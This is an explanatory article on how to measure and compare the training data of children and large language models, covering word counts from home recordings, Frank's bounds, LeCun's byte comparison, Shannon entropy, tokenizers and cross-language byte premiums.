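# Choosing units for comparing human and machine training data

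## What it means to measure training data

Training data is the material a learner learns from. The term comes from machine learning, where it means the text, images or recordings that developers feed to a program, which adjusts itself to fit them. Researchers now also apply the term to people, and compare human training data with that of machines. These comparisons usually involve a child or young adult and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

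Measured in words, a large language model's training data far exceeds a person's. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model processes and averages about three quarters of a word in English, so this is roughly 25 trillion words. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated that a five-year-old has received between 6 million and 60 million words, and a 20-year-old who reads a great deal up to 400 million. These are running words, so hearing "the" a thousand times counts as a thousand words. On these figures, the model received about 60,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old who has received 400 million, and about 4 million times as many as a five-year-old who has received 6 million.

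Language models' lead over children in training data disappears when the data is counted in bytes. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Paris in 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to about 100 trillion bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes his conclusion: "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs." DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to a similar number of bytes, at about four bytes per token.

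The child catches up with the model when data is measured in bytes because bytes can count what the child sees, whereas words can count only language. If only the language is counted, the child's 60 million words fill about 360 megabytes as text, and the model is as far ahead as before. Choosing a unit therefore also means choosing which experience to count. Machine learning researchers usually avoid this problem. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts words for language systems, images for vision systems and timesteps for game-playing systems, and warns that direct comparison works only within one domain. By that standard, a text model and a sighted child cannot be compared directly, because they do not share a domain.

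### How a language model and a child take in data

Developers first assemble a corpus, the text on which they will train the model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how they clean up a large collection of web pages and add more carefully chosen sources, such as code repositories and digitized books. Software then cuts the text into tokens. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the token that actually comes next would have received a higher probability. It does this across the whole corpus. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts one part of its data from another.

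DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens cover only this first stage. The company then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The 33 trillion figure excludes the text that models generate and learn from in these later stages.

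A child's nearest equivalent to a training corpus is everything that has reached the child's senses, which, as Frank points out, includes touch, taste, smell and bodily sensation as well as sight and sound. Much of the speech comes from conversations the child takes part in. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* compares the way developers train a language model to sitting a baby in front of a web browser that pulls up random pages all day. Children also produce some of their own data. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes eight-month-olds in highchairs who throw their toys to the floor, one after another, and watch them fall. A language model in the first stage of its training has no comparable influence over the data it receives next.

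A developer can count a training corpus exactly, though many keep the number secret, while researchers have only samples of what children hear and see. The best recordings come from small cameras that children wear on their heads. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) lists the main collections: SAYCam, with about 400 hours from three children, and BabyView, with 863 hours of video from 31 children between 6 and 30 months old. BabyView averages about 28 hours per child, or two to three days of waking life. Any total for what a child has heard or seen is extrapolated from samples like these.

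### Bits, bytes and three pages of text

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A byte is eight bits. Engineers also use "bit" for one binary digit in a computer's memory, even if its value was predictable, and mixing the two uses causes much confusion. Storage size is the number of binary digits a record takes up in a given file format. Entropy uses the first sense of "bit" and is the average number of bits needed to record a signal once everything predictable about it has been used to shorten the record.

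The definition of entropy goes back to 1948 and to Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its entropy in bits per symbol is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

H is zero only when one symbol is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n symbols are equally likely. In a language, earlier letters change the odds on later ones, so the probabilities must account for the preceding text. A letter with a probability of one half takes one bit to record, and a letter with a probability of one eighth takes three. Entropy is the average number of bits per letter when the predictions are as good as possible. Redundancy is the predictable part of the signal, which Shannon expressed as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum.

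Three pages each contain 3,000 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space. The first repeats a single letter, the second is ordinary English, and the third is random characters. A plain text file uses one byte per character, so each page takes up 3,000 bytes.

| Page | Storage size | Entropy per character | Entropy of the page | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter repeated | 3,000 bytes | 0 bits | about 0 | 100% |
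| English | 3,000 bytes | about 1 bit | about 375 bytes | about 80% |
| Random characters | 3,000 bytes | 4.75 bits | about 1,780 bytes | 0% |

A short note ("the letter A, 3,000 times") can replace the first page. Only a full list of its characters can replace the third, though its file still shrinks somewhat, because a byte can hold 256 different values and the page uses only 27.

The figure for English comes from experiments in prediction. Shannon's 1948 estimate of the redundancy was about 50 percent, but it ignored patterns longer than about eight letters. His follow-up, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), tested how well the next letter can be predicted from the letters before it. With up to 100 letters of context, the entropy fell to around one bit per letter. Developers now train language models on essentially the same task, as *Large language models and the entropy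 of English* (2025) points out, so a trained model can make the predictions. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model over 925 short stories from Reddit and recorded the probability it gave to each token that came next. These probabilities correspond to an average of about 3.7 bits per token, which at three to four characters per token is again roughly one bit per character. This is an upper bound, since a better predictor would give a lower number. The result also varies with the text, and is lower for children's stories than for adult fiction and higher for poetry.

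No figure this solid exists for sight, because the method needs a probability for whatever comes next. LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all possible video frames.

A signal that flows, such as the traffic along a nerve, is measured as a rate. Shannon's example was the teletype, a machine that sends typed characters down a wire. With 32 possible symbols, each can carry five bits, so a machine that sends ten symbols a second has a channel capacity of 50 bits per second. Channel capacity is the highest rate the line could reach. The information rate is how much the line actually conveys about its input per second, after subtracting what is lost to noise. If an operator types English on this teletype, the information rate is about 10 bits per second. If the operator holds down one key, the information rate is zero, but the capacity is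 still 50. An estimate for the optic nerve may be of either kind, and treating a capacity as an information rate makes the child's total too large.

### Available, received and learned

The page of random characters has the highest entropy of the three, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Entropy measures how hard a signal is to predict. Weaver (1949), explaining Shannon's theory to a general audience, warned against confusing "information" in this sense with meaning. How much of the signal reached a learner and how much the learner then knew are separate quantities, but people often quote a measure of one as if it measured another.

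The signal available is everything the learner could take in, such as the text on the internet or the light that falls on the eye. The signal received is the part the learner takes in. For a language model, that means the tokens left after developers clean the corpus. For a child's vision, it means the impulses that each eye sends to the brain along about a million retinal ganglion cell fibers. What the learner learned is a change in the learner, such as new words, a new skill, or better predictions.

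Counting the data a person receives, rather than the data available to them, can eliminate a very large human lead over machines. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post, estimates that the human senses take in about 159 petabytes by the age of 30. At five bytes per token, that is 31,728 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times DeepSeek's total. The author rightly calls this a high upper bound, because the count is closer to what reaches the sense organs than to what they pass on. Estimates of the traffic in the optic nerves are roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower, which cancels most or all of the lead.

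LeCun's comparison also mixes levels by comparing the storage size of text with an estimate of what reaches a child's brain. At one bit per character, the 100 trillion bytes of text would shrink to about an eighth of that size. The child's total would shrink too, since what the eye sees at one moment is mostly what it saw the moment before, but it is far harder to establish by how much.

The gap between data received and data learned is just as wide. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analyzed vocabulary records for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. In his model, a child learns a little about a word each time they hear it and knows the word once the total reaches a threshold. The model fits the records well only if children learn more from each hearing as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before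 saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children showed no such growth. His evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, so it cannot establish what causes the acceleration. It is still a problem for any comparison that treats a word heard at age one and a word heard at age three as equal amounts of data. Exposures at the same age also differ, because children overhear some words with nothing in view to show what they mean.

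A measure of data for learning would have to count only usable information, which is the part of a signal that a particular learner with limited computing power can learn from. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal measure of this kind, under which both highly repetitive data and random data score close to zero.

### The questions a comparison can serve

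Developmental psychologists want to know how children learn a language from so little of it. Frank's 2023 paper offers three candidate explanations: what evolution has built into the brain, the sights and sounds that accompany speech, and the social exchanges in which children hear it. *Baby Scale* (2026) adds a practical motive, which is that whatever makes children efficient might carry over to language models. Running words suit this question because children and models both receive them and both learn language. But a word count doesn't measure how closely the language in a learner's training resembles the language in the test, which *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) argues also matters.

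LeCun thinks text alone cannot produce general intelligence. He told an audience at Brown University that human-level AI will need sensory data from the real world (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown*, 2026). He counts bytes because his argument needs a unit that applies to both text and sight. But he also holds that much of the detail in video is unpredictable and that a learner should discard it, so on his own view the raw byte count overstates what a child can use.

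Writers on AI progress ask how far machine learning methods fall short of the brain. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares the roughly 200 million tokens a person takes in between birth and adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions used to train a leading model, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. (The low end of that range gives a factor of about 50,000.) If sensory input also counts, Patel puts the human total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far fewer than the model's. He is interested in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. For example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that even with 16 years of earlier physical experience included, this is three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla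 have needed for their self-driving cars. Such a comparison needs a measure of skill as well as a count of data, because it holds only if the teenager and the car have learned to drive about equally well.

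## Counting the words a person hears and reads

To estimate how many words a person has heard, researchers measure a rate on a few days, usually in children under four, and multiply it by months or years. The two main ways to measure the rate are visiting a family for an hour and transcribing what people say, or putting a recorder on the child for a whole day and using software to estimate the number of words.

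### Day-long recordings and automatic counts

The most widely used recorder is part of a system called LENA (Language Environment Analysis). The child wears it in a chest pocket, and the parents switch it on when the child wakes up. Software later cuts the audio into segments and labels each one as an adult woman, an adult man, the child wearing the recorder, another child, overlapping speech, television, noise or silence. For each clear adult segment, it detects the consonants and vowels and uses them to estimate the number of words. It doesn't identify the words themselves, so it produces a word count but no transcript.

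Recordings made between 2006 and 2009 with 329 English-speaking families around Denver averaged about 12,700 adult words a day, or a little under 1,100 an hour. The 3,213 usable recordings lasted 12 hours each, and the children were between 2 and 48 months old. At 12,700 words a day, a child hears about 390,000 words a month and 23 million by the age of five. Adults talked somewhat more around babies under five months, but the count stayed level after that, which gives some justification for applying one rate to several years.

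A single day's count is an unreliable measure of one family, though averages over hundreds of families are much steadier. When 52 of the Denver families recorded on two consecutive days, the average count fell by 12 percent from the first day to the second. For recordings made one to four months apart, the correlation between a family's counts was only about 0.4.

The software also makes mistakes. Its word count for 70 hours of recordings was on average only 2 percent lower than that of human transcribers, but overcounts and undercounts can cancel in an average. In *What Do North American Babies Hear*, Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues (2019) had trained listeners check 12,684 clips that the software had labeled as nearby adult speech, taken from day-long recordings of 61 babies in four cities. The listeners judged about 14 percent of the clips to be noise or too unclear to classify, and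 they disagreed with the software's label for the speaker's sex 22 percent of the time. The researchers could not measure how much adult speech the software missed, because the listeners heard only clips that it had labeled as adult.

Hour-long visits have a different problem, because the hour may not resemble the rest of the day. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* recounts the best-known study of this kind, in which Betty Hart and Todd Risley sent observers to 42 homes for one hour a month, at a time the parents chose. Children in the highest-income group heard a little over 2,000 words an hour from their main caregiver, and children in families on welfare heard about 600. Extrapolated to 14 hours a day for four years, that difference comes to about 29 million words, the source of the much-quoted "30-million-word gap". But only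 six children were in the welfare group, and the visits typically fell in the early evening, when families talk a lot. In the Denver recordings, the difference between children of college graduates and children of mothers without a high school diploma is about 4 million words by age four, and a gap of 30 million appears only between the most and least talkative 2 percent of families.

A later study recorded the same 44 infants in hour-long videos and day-long audio. The videos contained two to four times as many nouns per minute as the audio. Extrapolating from a short visit to a whole childhood therefore inflates the total by the same factor.

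### Frank's upper and lower bounds

Frank's 2023 paper sets a lower bound of 100,000 words a month and an upper bound of 1 million. By a child's fifth birthday, or 60 months, the totals are 6 million and 60 million words. By age 20, or 240 months, they are 24 million and 240 million, which Frank rounds to 30 million and 200 million.

He then adds reading to the upper figure. Two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, is more than 10 million words a year, and 10 to 15 years of this raises the total to as much as 400 million. That is an unusually large amount of reading. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults, the books alone take 14 to 21 hours a week.

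The upper bound looks reasonable when converted into an hourly rate. A million words a month is about 33,000 a day, or 2,700 an hour over a 12-hour day. According to *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach*, the averages in earlier studies run from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour, so Frank's upper bound is close to the highest of them. In one set of recordings of two- to four-year-olds, the most talkative family exceeded that bound, producing 45,478 adult words a day (about 1.4 million a month), while the least talkative produced 3,177 (about 97,000 a month). Frank's bounds therefore describe the spread between individual families quite well but are far too wide for the difference between group averages.

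Frank's lower bound has weaker support than this match suggests. He cites Bergelson and colleagues for it, but they say their study cannot supply a daily rate, because they sampled only stretches of conversation with at least ten clips of nearby adult speech and skipped the quiet parts of the day. Within those stretches, babies heard almost 19 minutes of adult speech an hour. Applying that figure to a 12-hour day, at 150 words a minute, would give about a million words a month, which is Frank's *upper* bound.

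Several methods now give overlapping estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lists three: 15 to 55 million from Hart and Risley's visits, 10 to 35 million from the Denver recordings, and 6 to 60 million from Frank. All three include the range from 15 to 35 million, so a writer who needs one number for an American five-year-old could reasonably use 25 million.

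Estimates for adults are based on much less evidence. The Denver analysis stops at 48 months because nobody had validated the software for older children. Frank calculated the totals for a 20-year-old by extending a young child's rate through school and adolescence, when a person hears teachers, friends and a good deal of recorded speech.

### Choices that change the total

The number of words counted depends on whether the count includes speech that the child overhears. In the sample that Bergelson and colleagues studied, 65 percent of adult speech sounded as if the speaker was addressing a child, so leaving out the rest would cut the average total by about a third. The child-directed share ranged from 17 to 100 percent across individual babies. It also rose with age, because the amount of child-directed speech stayed about the same between 3 and 20 months while overheard speech fell by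 roughly 45 seconds an hour with each month of age.

The decision whether to count overheard speech matters more in communities where adults seldom address small children. *Cross linguistic examination of young childrens everyday language experiences* describes work by Laura Shneidman, who compared children under three in Chicago with Yucatec Maya children in Mexico and found an almost tenfold difference in the share of speech directed to them. The same source reports that people speak directly to Tsimane' children in lowland Bolivia only infrequently. These children would be far behind children in Chicago in a count of child-directed words, but much closer if the count included all speech within earshot.

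Estimates of how much speech a child hears also depend on what counts as "within earshot". In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) analyzed long recordings from Bolivia under several definitions of input. The strictest counted only speech that was clear and near the child. The loosest also included overlapping voices, background voices and vocal sounds that are not language, and it gave an estimate of total input four times as high from the same recordings. This is a large part of why upper and lower bounds are hard to fix. The true figure lies somewhere between the two estimates, because the strict count leaves out speech that a child may well learn from and the loose count includes sounds that nobody could learn words from.

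An adult word count also omits speech from other children. Marisa Casillas has studied children's language experience in a Tseltal Maya community in Mexico and on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, and researchers working in such rural communities repeatedly discuss how much siblings, cousins and playmates talk to small children. Alejandrina Cristia's 2023 systematic review found consistently higher rates of input in urban societies than in rural ones. LENA's adult count would exaggerate that difference wherever children do much of the talking.

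Television can affect the count as much as any of this. LENA classes electronic sound separately and excludes it from the word count, and Frank's bounds cover only language from people around the child. If a program contains 100 spoken words a minute, two hours of it a day adds 12,000 words, almost as many as the adults contribute in an average Denver home. Whether to include these words depends on the purpose. They seem to belong in a comparison with a text corpus, since nobody addressed that text to the model either. In a study of how toddlers learn to talk, they would inflate the total with speech that may teach a toddler little.

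The estimate of waking hours has only a small effect on a five-year total. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) uses sleep data to estimate that a child is awake for 8.5 hours a day at birth and 13 hours at age five, which gives about 20,600 waking hours over the five years. A flat 12 hours a day gives 21,900, only 6 percent more, although it overstates waking time in the first six months by a third. A less obvious error is to multiply the average words per hour from a day-long recording by waking hours instead of clock hours. The recording includes naps, so this subtracts them twice.

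An audio recorder could miss almost all the language that a deaf child receives from signing parents. Dupoux (2018), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that gestures mostly accompany language in communities that speak, but are the main way to convey it in communities that sign. Signs could be counted from video instead, but one sign doesn't always correspond to one English word.

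### Patel's 200 million

The hourly rates above can be used to check the figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 12 hours a day and 18 years, that is 158 million words, or about 210 million tokens at three quarters of a word per token, so the arithmetic is sound.

The rate is on the high side for speech alone, nearly double the Denver average, which would yield about 83 million words in 18 years. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), a mathematical study of word learning, uses published rates of 600 to 3,000 words an hour. Its cautious scenario, with 600 words an hour and eight hours of attention a day, gives 32 million words in 18 years. Its middle scenario, with 1,800 words an hour and 12 hours a day, gives 142 million. But Patel's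 figure also covers reading, and ten years of reading at Frank's rate would add 100 million words to the Denver total, bringing it above Patel's. A fair round number for a young adult who reads a lot is 200 million, but that could easily be double the true count for someone who rarely reads.

Patel's "close to a million fold" is less well supported. It requires a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, a size found only in the upper part of his range for leading models. With DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 165,000.

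### Training a model on a child's budget of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, uses these estimates to limit training data. Entrants train language models on no more than 10 million running words in one track and 100 million in another, and the organizers compare the results on tests of grammar. At the Denver average, a child reaches 10 million words shortly after turning two and 100 million at about age 21. At Frank's upper bound, the ages are 10 months and a little over eight years. Yang and colleagues point out that the two limits miss the period that matters most for research on grammar. Between the ages of three and five, when children master many difficult constructions, they have heard roughly 10 to 50 million words, so Yang's group built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words to cover that range.

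A budget in words fixes the amount of language but leaves its kind open. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, examined what the models in this line of research had actually trained on:

| Corpus | Transcribed speech | Speech directed to children |
|---|---|---|
| First BabyLM corpus | 56% | 11% |
| Second BabyLM corpus | 58% | 29% |
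| Winning entry, second challenge | about 19% | about 10% |
| Winning entry in the 10-million-word track, third challenge | 58% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues, 10 to 50 million words | 75% | 40% falling to 18% |

The rules of the second BabyLM challenge let entrants supply their own text. The winner trained on equal parts of the official BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model. Babies hear speech rather than read text, and 65 percent of the adult speech in the homes that Bergelson and colleagues sampled was child-directed.

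The categories in the table also include more than their labels suggest. "Transcribed speech" includes film and television subtitles, which are often translations of a script. Much of the child-directed speech comes from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, and a good part of that is the children's own speech. Bazin and colleagues add that researchers haven't agreed on what a realistic mixture would be. Children hear storybooks from an early age, and books contain rarer words and more complex sentences than conversation does, so a corpus of only conversation would be unrealistic too. A child also hears each sentence once, while the current rules allow a model to go through its budget as many as ten times.

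Some of the padding is there because transcripts of what children hear are scarce. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* reports that the English transcripts from BabyView, the head-camera collection, contain 4.67 million words after cleaning. All the recorded families together therefore supply less than half of the smaller BabyLM budget. For his 2026 study of word learning, Frank assembled 24 million words from many homes in CHILDES, and he treats the whole collection as roughly equal to what one three-year-old has heard.

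### The gap in words at the end of 2026

In 2023, Frank put the difference in language input between people and language models at three to five orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 100,000 times. His main examples were GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model for which he gives one trillion. DeepSeek has since disclosed 33 trillion tokens, one of the largest totals from any developer. The table converts both corpora to words, at three quarters of a word per token, and divides them by Frank's bounds.

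| Person | Words received | Chinchilla's corpus is larger by | DeepSeek V4's corpus is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower bound | 6 million | 125,000 times | 4.1 million times |
| Five-year-old, upper bound | 60 million | 12,500 times | 410,000 times |
| 20-year-old, lower bound | 24 million | 31,000 times | 1 million times |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 1,900 times | 62,000 times |

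The gap now ranges from just under five orders of magnitude to between six and seven. It has changed only because machines train on more text. DeepSeek's corpus is 33 times the size of Chinchilla's, while there is no sign that children hear more words than they did in 2023. For a five-year-old who has heard 25 million words, the ratio is almost exactly a million, so Patel's phrase fits that child better than the adult he applies it to.

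Disputes over how to count a child's words matter little when the ratios are this large. The definitions that Scaff and colleagues tried differ fourfold, which would move a ratio from a million to one down to 250,000 to one. Reading can double an adult's total, and heavy television viewing might double a toddler's. If all three applied together, the total would rise sixteenfold, and the model would still have received tens of thousands of times as many words. The disputes matter a great deal when researchers compare one child with another or decide how many words a "child-sized" corpus should contain.

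### What a word count leaves out

A running-word total does not distinguish between speakers. In the recordings that Bergelson and colleagues analyzed, babies heard two to three times as much speech from women as from men, so a baby's evidence about how a language sounds comes mostly from female voices, and often from one or two people. A language model's text corpus contains no sound and comes from millions of writers.

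LENA also counts the words in a mother's question to her child the same way as the words in her phone call in the same room. Infants hear several sources of sound at once, as Dupoux notes, and have to work out which of them are speech before they can learn from any of the words. In a text corpus, someone has already separated the language from the noise and put spaces between the words.

Two samples with equal word counts can also have quite different content. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank took 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and trained small models on each sample. For all 16 homes, the models predicted new speech from the home they had trained on better than speech from the other homes. About 95 percent of this advantage came from words missing from a model's training sample, which made up only 6 percent of the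 test. Such words can include family names and the names of unusual household objects. The advantage was still detectable in recordings made six to twelve months later.

Finally, adults often talk to small children about things both can see, and they point, look and hold objects up as they speak. Bazin and colleagues doubt that a word from the television helps a child as much as a word in such an exchange. Day-long audio can't show whether they are right, because it doesn't show whether a cup was on the table when somebody said "cup".

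## Converting words into tokens and bytes

The comparison between a child's words and DeepSeek's corpus relied on the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. This rule works well for ordinary English prose but less well for other kinds of text and many other languages. Converting tokens to bytes can give three different answers for the same corpus.

### How a tokenizer cuts up text

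A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build one with byte-pair encoding. They start with a sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters or bytes. A program finds the two neighboring pieces that occur together most often in the sample, for example "t" and "h", and adds "th" to the vocabulary. It then counts again, treating "th" as one piece, and may find that "th" and "e" are now the most frequent pair. It continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose beforehand. Common words end up as single tokens, while a rare word such as "ibex" may take two or three.

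A larger vocabulary can include longer pieces of text, so it splits the same text into fewer tokens. *Parameter Golf* (2026), which describes a contest to build very compact language models, gives an average of 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 entries and 3.7 bytes for one of 8,192. (A character in English text normally takes one byte.) The differences are small between much larger vocabularies. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared the tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which have about 128,000 and 248,000 entries. Their averages on the same documents differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 bytes per token.

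The kind of text has a larger effect. *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports that the tokenizer of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, averages 4.8 characters per token on web pages, 4.6 on Wikipedia, 4.0 on stories and 3.9 on poetry. Single documents vary even more, with averages from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token in the old books and scientific papers that Lufkin and colleagues examined. Numerals, rare words and scanning errors lower the average because they break up into short tokens.

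An English word and the space after it take up between five and six characters. A token is about three quarters of a word at four characters per token, and about nine tenths at 4.8. The difference between these ratios hardly matters when a model has received more than 100,000 times as many words as a child, but it would matter when comparing two child-sized corpora.

### Three sizes for the same token

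The size of a token in bytes can mean the space its index number takes up, the length of the text it represents, or the entropy of that text. The table gives the size under each meaning for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and for 100 million words of English, which is about 133 million tokens. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

| What is measured | Size of one token | 15 trillion tokens | 100 million words |
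|---|---|---|---|
| Index number | 2 bytes | 30 terabytes | 267 megabytes |
| English text | about 4 bytes | 60 terabytes | 533 megabytes |
| Entropy, at one bit per character | about 4 bits | 7.5 terabytes | 67 megabytes |

The index number comes from how software stores a corpus after splitting it into tokens. It replaces each token with the token's position in the vocabulary, so "the" might become 279. Two bytes can represent 65,536 numbers, which was enough for many older vocabularies. Llama 3.1's vocabulary needs 17 bits per token and Qwen3.5's needs 18. Programmers seldom use three-byte numbers, so they would normally store each of these indexes in four bytes. That would double the first row of the table, which would then equal the second row by coincidence. The size of the index depends on the vocabulary and the file format, so it is useful for estimating storage but almost useless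 for measuring how much language the corpus contains.

The second row is for comparing text with text. At three quarters of a word per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 11.25 trillion words. At the same rate, a child's 100 million words are about 133 million tokens, which at four bytes per token is a little over half a gigabyte. The model has about 112,500 times as much text as the child. This ratio is the same in every row of the table, whether the unit is words, tokens or bytes, because the conversion factors cancel out as long as both sides use the same ones.

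### How many bits the text contains

The third row assumes one bit per character, the top of the 0.6 to 1.0 bit range that Lufkin and colleagues attribute to Shannon. Researchers have since used language models to measure how this figure changes with contexts much longer than Shannon's 100 letters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports values within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, but the number of bits per character is still declining slowly at 10,000. In Lufkin and colleagues' study, models' uncertainty about the next token in a book fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits as the preceding text grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes. Neither study found a point in ordinary prose at which more context stopped helping, so the final number of bits per character for English is not settled.

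Recent models compress some texts to well below one bit per character. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on news articles published in 2026, a year after the models' release, so the models could not have memorized them. The largest model tested needed 0.60 bits per byte. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens of text would come to 4.5 terabytes, rather than 7.5 at one bit per character. The same model needed 1.87 bits per byte for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, much of which consists of invented words.

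The size of an ordinary compressed file is a poor substitute for such a measurement. The compression program gzip used 3.03 bits per byte for the same news articles, five times as many as the language model, because it mostly exploits repeated strings of characters and doesn't use grammar or knowledge of the world.

Better predictors will probably lower these figures further. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of data. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test data comes from OpenAI's codebase, so the results give no new value for English.

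Comparing such scores between models requires bits per byte instead of bits per token. A tokenizer with longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. The usual formula adds up the bits for all tokens and divides by the length of the text:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₜ) / B

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in the text, and B is the text's length in bytes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

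All these measurements also assume a reader who already knows English. The trained model's knowledge is in its parameters, which are also needed to recover the text from the compressed version. The smallest model Greene tested has 600 million parameters, which take up 600 megabytes at one byte each. That is more than the 533 megabytes of text in the child's 100 million words. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the parameters add almost nothing to the total.

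A child starts without knowing the language, so their early input is much less predictable to them than the 67 megabytes in the table imply. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) gives an idea of the difference, using a model that had trained only on artificial data before it read Wikipedia in six languages. The model began at eight bits per byte, which is no better than guessing, and after a million bytes it needed 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

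### Disclosed corpus sizes

The table converts the sizes that developers have published for several corpora, using the English averages of three quarters of a word and four bytes per token.

| Model | Year | Tokens | Words, if all English | Text, if all English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 60 terabytes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 11 trillion | 59 terabytes |
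| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion | 27 trillion | 144 terabytes |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | 40 trillion | 30 trillion | 160 terabytes |
| DeepSeek V4, larger model | 2026 | 33 trillion | 25 trillion | 132 terabytes |

The figures in the last two columns are rough because the corpora include computer code and text in many languages, not just English prose. Llama 4 Scout's total also includes tokens that represent images and video, which have no equivalent in words. Small models can also be trained on large corpora. *Large language models and the entropy of English* gives 4 trillion tokens for a version of OLMo 2 with only about a billion parameters, and up to 9 trillion for a Llama 3.2 model of similar size.

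### Why bytes favor some languages

Nearly all text on the web uses UTF-8, an encoding that stores each character in one to four bytes. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and an Arabic letter takes two. Characters in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, take three. A Chinese text still takes fewer than three times as many bytes as its English translation, because a Chinese character usually conveys more than an English letter and the text needs fewer of them.

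Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured the combined effect by comparing translations of the same text. They define the byte premium of one language relative to another as the ratio of the bytes each needs for the same content:

byte premium of A relative to B = bytes in language A / bytes in language B

"A Bit of a Problem: Measurement Disparities in Dataset Sizes Across Languages" reports byte premiums relative to English for 1,155 languages, ranging from below 0.75 to over 5. Burmese has a premium of 5.10, so a Burmese text takes up about five times as many bytes as its English translation. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, which makes a gigabyte of Georgian equivalent to about 230 megabytes of English. If a Burmese child and an English-speaking child heard the same conversations in their own languages, the Burmese transcript would be about five times as large.

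Much of the difference comes from the encoding, and compression removes a good part of it. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with gzip, a premium of 4.0 shrank to about 1.7. In their tests, training data amounts adjusted for the premium predicted how well multilingual models performed in each language somewhat better than the reported amounts did, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Token counts differ between languages in a similar way, so switching to tokens doesn't solve the problem.

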